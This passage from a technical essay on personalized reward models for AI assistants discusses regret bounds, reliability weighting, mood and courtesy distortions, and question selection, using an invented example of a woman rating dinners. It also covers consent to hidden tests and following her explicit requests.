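Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, turns this idea into a theorem about regret, the satisfaction users lose when the system doesn't give them their best response. The result depends on whether users' weights cover every direction in the features that could change somebody's best response. If they do, a simple system can keep its total regret within a fixed limit, however long it runs, by repeatedly refitting its model and favouring responses with high estimated scores. If they don't,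 Kang argues, regret keeps growing, at least in proportion to the logarithm of time. In a simulation with 10 diverse users, the system made most of its mistakes early in a run of 400,000 rounds.

The claim that diversity is necessary looks weaker than the claim that it is sufficient. Kang's background assumptions are that the possible models form a closed and bounded set and that each user's best response always beats the second best by at least some fixed margin. These two assumptions seem to guarantee the diversity condition. If two possible models have almost the same user weights and give almost the same scores to every response, the margin means the same response must be best under both, so the confusion that would cause lasting regret can't arise. Kang's result for learning from a fixed dataset uses only these two assumptions.

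It still makes sense for a developer to recruit early users with varied combinations of tastes, not just many users. But the theorem also assumes that each user's weights never change and that choices follow a Bradley-Terry model or its extension to several options. It therefore doesn't account for the effects of mood or politeness on feedback.

### Giving unreliable judgments less weight

In reliability-weighted training, doubtful judgments change the model less. In the curry and risotto example, suppose one recorded choice in ten is wrong because the woman tapped the wrong dish or the assistant misread her. The model gave her a 12 percent chance of choosing the risotto, so a correct record of that choice has a probability of 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.11, and a wrong record has a probability of 0.1 × 0.88 = 0.09. The chance that the record is wrong is therefore about 45 percent. Allowing for this makes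 the first change to the weights about half as large.

Lee and colleagues' formula also reduces the influence of comparisons on which a user's preference styles disagree. Replacing it with the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula lowered accuracy on PRISM from 61.8 to 58.2 percent.

Cai and colleagues give extra weight in training to users whose choices the model predicts badly, so that it also learns unusual tastes. This makes sense if those users have clear preferences that few others share, but if their choices are mostly guesses, the extra weight makes the model fit noise.

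In support of this approach, Cai and colleagues report accuracy for the tenth of PRISM users for whom each model was least accurate. Their own model scored about 38 percent on this group, but chance would produce a similar score even if the model served everyone equally well. With nine test comparisons per person, as in Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM, and a true accuracy of 65 percent for every user, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37 percent. Removing the extra weight lowered the group's score by less than a point, which is within the variation between runs.

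Reliability weights also can't remove a consistent distortion. Someone who always picks the assistant's own recipes out of courtesy looks perfectly reliable, because she makes the same choice every time.

### Are the preferences stable?

All these methods assume that a user's past choices express a preference that will also govern her next ones. Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence that some PRISM participants contradict themselves casts doubt on this, as do Cai and colleagues' results on Reddit summaries. Cai and colleagues' model predicted 69.0 percent of choices for users with 150 comparisons each in its training data and 69.5 percent for new users with 50 each, so three times as much personal data made no visible difference. Fifty comparisons may already be enough to fit only two weights per person, but the result would also be expected if the model had learned mostly what all users share.

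A developer could test the assumption that a user's taste is stable by fitting two models to her choices, one to the first half and one to a random half drawn from the same period as the test choices. Both should predict about equally well if her taste is stable, while the model fitted to older choices should do worse if it drifts. If neither beats the pooled model, either she has no consistent preference or the features don't capture it.

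### How distortions pass a held-out test

Researchers usually judge a personal reward model on choices held out of training. This shows whether the model can predict more choices of the same kind, but not why the user made them.

Suppose the assistant always offers the woman two recipes and puts the quicker one on top. In 40 of 100 pairs she has a real preference, and in half of those she prefers the quicker dish. In the other 60 she has no preference and taps the top recipe nine times out of ten. One model has learned her real tastes and guesses when she has no preference. Another has learned only that she "likes quick dishes". The table shows how many held-out choices each model would predict correctly.

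| Model | Quicker recipe always on top | Order randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Knows her real tastes | 40 + 30 = 70% | 40 + 30 = 70% |
| "Likes quick dishes" | 20 + 54 = 74% | 20 + 30 = 50% |

With the usual layout, the wrong model scores higher on the held-out test, so a developer who trusted that test would choose it. A larger test would only make the developer more confident. Randomising the order reveals the mistake, because the user's habit then no longer favours quick dishes.

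A model can also pass the test by learning the user's mood. If the developer splits ratings at random, ratings from the same bad evening end up in both the training set and the test set. A model that has learned to subtract two points on that date will predict the test ratings well, but the adjustment won't help it predict next week's ratings. If most of her choices come from a stressful month when she wanted comfort food, the model will learn that she prefers comfort food, and the held-out choices will fit that preference. Keeping whole days or weeks out of training makes it harder for a model to pass this way.

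Courtesy needs a different remedy because it may not vary from week to week. If she favours replies that praise her cooking, she will do so in both the training data and the test data. The developer needs test data where she lacks that motive, such as choices between recipes with the source hidden, or a record of which dishes she cooks again.

The more flexible a personal model is, the more of these distortions it can learn. A model with two weights can learn a habit only if the habit correlates with its shared features, as tapping the top recipe did with quickness. A large embedding or a set of user-specific internal weights can fit many more patterns. Xu and colleagues' method could then spread a distortion further by using the distorted model to label thousands of responses the woman has never seen.

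Written profiles have an advantage because the user can read them. If the profile says that she likes quick meals, she can reply that she enjoys slow cooking and was only tapping the first recipe on the screen.

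## Estimating taste, mood and relationship together

If a personal reward model treats every reaction as a sign of taste, the woman's bad moods and politeness will distort its estimate of her preferences. An assistant could instead estimate her taste, her mood and her relationship with it together, using the rating equation and the checks that food scientists developed. This procedure is a proposal based on the evidence. Researchers have tested some of its parts separately, but nobody has tried the whole on real users. The dinners in the example are invented.

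### A likelihood for ratings, choices and remarks

A likelihood is the probability a model assigns to the feedback a person actually gave. The assistant multiplies together the likelihoods of all the woman's reactions, then multiplies the result by a prior based on other users. It looks for the values of taste, mood and kindness that make this product largest.

A rating follows the full rating equation. Its likelihood is a bell curve with variance σ², for random error, centred on

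a + b·u(x, t) + m(t) + r(s).

A choice between two dishes on the same occasion depends only on differences:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(b·[u(A, t) − u(B, t)] + r(source of A) − r(source of B)).

As before, a and any mood that affects both dishes equally cancel out. The formula treats one rating point as equal to one unit of Bradley-Terry score, an assumption that a developer would have to check on other users.

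For a remark, let G(u) = sigmoid(b·u) be the chance that she would call the result good if the assistant asked her plainly. Then

P(remark) = g·G(u) + h·[1 − G(u)],

where g and h are how often she makes such a remark, in that context, after good and bad results. If g equals h, as with routine thanks, the remark leaves the estimate unchanged, just as if the clear-verdict check had discarded it.

The method here doesn't model the absence of feedback, so it wastes some information. In *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, Koren and Bell improved their predictions of Netflix ratings by also using which films a customer had chosen to rate, whatever the ratings were.

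### What the data can separate

Suppose the woman has rated only the assistant's recipes. Adding a point to her generosity a and subtracting a point from the relationship term r leaves every predicted rating the same, so no number of these ratings can show which of the two is high. Other pairs of explanations have the same problem:

| Two explanations | When they look the same | What separates them |
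|---|---|---|
| She is generous to everyone, or kind to the assistant | All the recipes come from the assistant | Recipes from another source, or with the source hidden |
| Her ratings contain error, or her taste is drifting | She rates each dish once | Ratings of the same dish after short and long gaps |
| She had a bad day, or the dishes were bad | She rates only new dishes that day | An anchor item on the same day |

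Software will still print an estimate for each term, because the prior determines how the total is split between them. Suppose the prior gives a and r a standard deviation of 0.5 points each, and her ratings are a point higher than expected. The software will assign half a point to each. Even after thousands of ratings, the standard deviation of each term would fall only to 0.35. A developer should therefore compare each term's uncertainty before and after the data, and distrust the estimate of any term whose uncertainty has barely shrunk.

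A more elaborate model can't make up for data the assistant never collected. Ghafouri and colleagues list the data that each check needs, such as responses to randomly ordered options to identify people who take the first acceptable answer.

### One month of dinners

The woman reacts twelve times in a month. The anchor is a cheese sandwich that she makes for lunch and usually rates 6.

| Day | Sandwich | Dinner |
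|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | Risotto: 7 |
| 8 | 4 | Stew: 5 |
| 15 | 6 | Lentils: 5 |
| 17 | – | Curry: "Thanks for trying!" |
| 19 | – | Lentils: "Wonderful, lentils again" |
| 22 | 6 | Stew: 8 |
| 27 | – | Chooses stew over risotto, and risotto over lentils |

Suppose other users rate each dish 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. As in earlier examples, her mood typically shifts a day's ratings by 1.5 points, random error is typically 1 point, neutral is 5 and b is 1. Her taste doesn't drift during the month. She makes remarks like the one about lentils after 2 percent of good results and 8 percent of bad ones.

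The calculation for the stew goes like this.

1. On day 8 the sandwich scored 2 points below its usual rating, so the anchor correction raises the stew's 5 to 6.4. On day 22 the sandwich scored its usual 6, so the stew's 8 stays as it is.
2. Each corrected rating has an error variance of 1.69, made up of 1 for random error and 0.69 for what remains unknown about her mood. Without the sandwich it would be 3.25.
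3. The assistant averages the two corrected ratings with the prior, weighting each by one over its variance. The result is (6/2.25 + 6.4/1.69 + 8/1.69) / (1/2.25 + 2/1.69), or about 6.9.
4. Her choice of stew over risotto raises this to 7.0.

The next table gives the estimated usual rating of each dish, plus or minus one standard deviation. The uncorrected version uses the same prior and choices, but ignores mood and counts "wonderful" as a 9 and the thanks as an 8. The middle version interprets the remarks properly and allows for moods of unknown size, but has no sandwich ratings.

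| Dish | Uncorrected | Corrected, no anchor | Corrected, with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stew | 6.6 ± 0.6 | 6.7 ± 0.9 | 7.0 ± 0.7 |
| Risotto | 6.7 ± 0.7 | 6.2 ± 1.0 | 6.1 ± 0.9 |
| Lentils | 6.6 ± 0.6 | 4.9 ± 1.0 | 4.9 ± 0.9 |
| Curry | 7.4 ± 0.8 | 6.0 ± 1.5 | 6.0 ± 1.5 |

The uncorrected assistant would suggest curry next because of a polite thank-you, and it could barely distinguish the other three dishes. It would also be more confident than either corrected version. Interpreting the remarks correctly fixes most of this. If the assistant ignored both remarks and took no account of mood, the lentils would fall to 5.2, but the stew and the risotto would remain almost level at 6.6 and 6.5. Adding the sandwich ratings separates those two, raising the chance that she really likes the stew more than the risotto from 65 percent to 81 percent.

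Once the assistant has her rating and her choices, her sarcastic remark lowers its estimate of how much she likes lentils only slightly, from 5.2 to 4.9. Even that drop may be too large if she was just bored with lentils that week.

All these figures still include any points she adds out of kindness to the assistant. If she adds up to one point, her true rating of the stew is between 6 and 7, and this month's feedback cannot narrow that range. The example also makes the procedure look better than it might on real data, because the invented data fit its assumptions. If stew is a comfort food that she enjoys more on bad days, the assistant should have lowered the 5 instead of raising it.

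### Choosing the next question

The usual way to choose a question is by expected information, meaning how much the answer will reduce uncertainty on average. For bell-shaped estimates, it is

information = ½ × log₂(variance before / variance after),

measured in bits. One bit halves the standard deviation. The table applies this formula at the end of the month, assuming that the relationship term is typically about 0.7 points.

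| Next question | What it measures | No anchor that day | With an anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the curry | Liking for a dish with no rating yet | 0.38 bits | 0.61 bits |
| Rate the stew a third time | Liking for a familiar dish | 0.11 bits | 0.20 bits |
| Rate a similar stew with its source hidden | The relationship term | 0.09 bits | 0.14 bits |

A rating of the sandwich alone gives no information about any dinner. It adds 0.23 bits to a rating of the curry, less than a rating of a second new dish would add. If the woman will answer only four questions next month, asking about four new dishes without anchors yields about 1.5 bits, while asking about two new dishes with anchors yields 1.2.

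Repeat ratings and hidden sources are more useful than their scores indicate. A repeat rating also helps to measure her random error. Of the three questions, only a recipe with its source hidden can show whether she rates the assistant's recipes more kindly, which matters mainly when the assistant compares them with a cookbook's. A sensible plan would be to ask mostly about new dishes and to ask for a repeat rating when she happens to cook something again.

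Asking people to rate items again improves recommendations. In *Rate it again*, Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) reported very significant gains in accuracy when they used people's second ratings to clean the first. But the method works for only a few rounds. In *Assessment of Prediction Techniques* (2017), 110 people repeatedly rated photographs of European landmarks, and only the second to fourth rounds gave stable results.

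The wording and content of a question also affect the answer. If two recipes differ in heat, cost and cooking time, the woman may choose between them on cost alone. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which concerns robots, describes a method that picks the most informative pair while modelling how much each feature will influence the answer to that question.

### How much a few questions gain

The most relevant experiment with real people is the food test in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025). Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues recruited 960 people for tests on food and images. In the food test, a language model wrote 20 answers to a question such as "What should I cook for dinner tonight?" Participants compared answers two at a time, and the system then picked one for them. The table shows how often people, judging by their own tastes, preferred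 that pick to the model's default answer.

| How the system chose | After 5 comparisons | After 10 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs chosen to be informative | 79% | 86% |
| Pairs chosen at random | 73% | 77% |
| An answer picked at random, no comparisons | 44% | 44% |

Asking any questions at all made the largest difference. Choosing the pairs well added another 9 points after ten comparisons. That gain is slightly less than two standard errors, though it was 11 points among participants who played an assigned character.

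The system learns quickly because it treats every answer as free of error and rules out any set of tastes that contradicts an answer. Pădurean and colleagues consider this assumption realistic for short sessions on one task, but it would be risky over a month. If each pair of dishes differed by one point, the woman would choose the one she likes more 73 percent of the time, so the chance that ten answers all matched her tastes would be about 4 percent.

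Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) allow for inconsistent feedback in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They fit one user's weights in a factored reward model, pulling the weights towards zero, and then show the user the pair of responses whose predicted outcome is most uncertain. Their method needs 10 to 20 comparisons, and real users preferred its answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67 percent of the time.

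Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, compared ways of questioning simulated users whom an assistant would help with ten tasks. Asking about everything took 13.5 questions per user, while their selective method asked 3.7 and kept 84 percent of the benefit. After penalties for effort and lost privacy, the selective method scored highest, at 6.76, compared with 6.29 for asking nothing and 4.92 for asking everything.

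People can also volunteer preferences that an assistant wouldn't think to ask about. In a summarising task in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), success rates often approached 100 percent when users could comment on a draft as well as answer questions. The paper describes such talkative users as unusual, but a comment box adds no work for the woman if she leaves it empty.

### When to ask, and when to leave the estimate alone

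A question can be informative and still useless, because the answer may not change what the assistant does. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, therefore compare the best action now with the best action after each possible answer:

value of a question = average value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now.

The system asks the most valuable question if its value outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise acts. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

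At the end of the woman's month, the stew leads the risotto by 0.9 points, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Serving the stew loses an average of 0.11 points compared with always knowing which dish she likes more, so even a perfect answer from her would gain only 0.11 points for one dinner. If a question annoys her as much as losing 0.3 points, the assistant should suggest the stew without asking.

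Over ten such dinners, however, a perfect answer would be worth 1.1 points. Wang and colleagues' method accounts for this reuse. Over 20 tasks, about a third of the missing preferences worth learning were not worth asking about for any single task. A rule that considered only the current task learned 5 percent of these, and the selective method learned 80 percent. Learning 80 percent is probably too much, since a system that knew the users' answers and future tasks in advance chose to learn only 45 percent. The simulated users also never changed their minds, whereas an answer about stew loses value as her taste changes.

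Where the woman has given no usable verdict, as with the curry, the assistant should fall back on the population's average preferences, which can be hard to beat. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) scored answers on a scale where 0 was a system that knew nothing about anyone's preferences and 100 was one given the user's full profile. A system that used average preferences and asked no questions scored 72 to 82, depending on the subject. Asking five well-chosen questions raised the scores to between 77 and 87. A questioner trained by reinforcement learning asked mostly the same things whatever people replied, and it did worse than using average preferences in three of the four subjects. These users were simulated too, and they answered consistently.

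The fallback can be partial. Koren and Bell estimate a customer's generosity by adding up how far each rating exceeds the prediction and dividing by the number of ratings plus ten. A customer whose first three ratings are each a star too high gets an adjustment of 3/13, or 0.23 stars. After thirty such ratings, the adjustment is 0.75 stars.

Some remarks do express a judgment, but the assistant can't be sure whether g or h is larger. A wrong guess would move the estimate in the wrong direction, so the assistant should ask a plain question or leave the estimate unchanged.

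### Consent, and what the person says she wants

A month of sandwich ratings also records the woman's bad days, and she may not want a recipe app to keep that record. She would lose little by refusing. In the example, the assistant reaches the same corrected order of dishes without the sandwich ratings, but is less sure of it. Questions about mood should therefore be optional. If she agrees to them, the assistant can correct the day's ratings and then delete the mood estimate, which doesn't help predict later days.

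Hidden tests raise a different objection, because they work best when the person doesn't notice them. Leaving the source off a recipe withholds information, but presenting a cookbook's recipe as the assistant's own is a lie. Tasters in a laboratory know that the codes on their cups hide what they are drinking, and the woman could similarly agree in advance to occasional unlabelled recipes and see the results afterwards. Knowing about the test may lead her to guess the source, which may weaken the test, but that drawback is acceptable. Deliberately making a recipe worse is harder to defend, even with her consent, because she has to eat the result.

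The most serious objection is that she gave the stew a 5 and the assistant recorded 6.4. She knows what she thought of her dinner, and a company has an obvious interest in explaining away low ratings. But the 6.4 is meant to predict how she would rate the stew on an ordinary evening, not to record what she thought of it that night. The prediction could be wrong, so the developer should check whether corrected ratings predict her later ratings and choices better than the originals do. If they don't, the assistant should stop correcting her ratings.

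The assistant also has to correct for good days. On day 3 she rated the sandwich a point above its usual score, so the assistant lowered the risotto's 7 to 6.3. If it corrected only for bad days, it would gradually come to overestimate how much she liked things.

The assistant should not adjust an instruction as it would a rating, even if doing so would make its estimates more accurate. A rating of 5 is evidence of how much the woman likes the stew, but "no more stew" is a request, and the assistant should follow it. Often she hasn't said what she wants, and then the assistant can explain its reasoning. Bose and colleagues recommend telling users when an answer rests on inferred preferences and letting them correct the inference, and Wang and colleagues want users to be able to see, edit and delete what a system has learned. The assistant could tell the woman that she rated the stew low on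 a day when she also rated her sandwich low, and ask whether to suggest it again. If she says no, it should stop suggesting stew, even if its own estimate is still 7.
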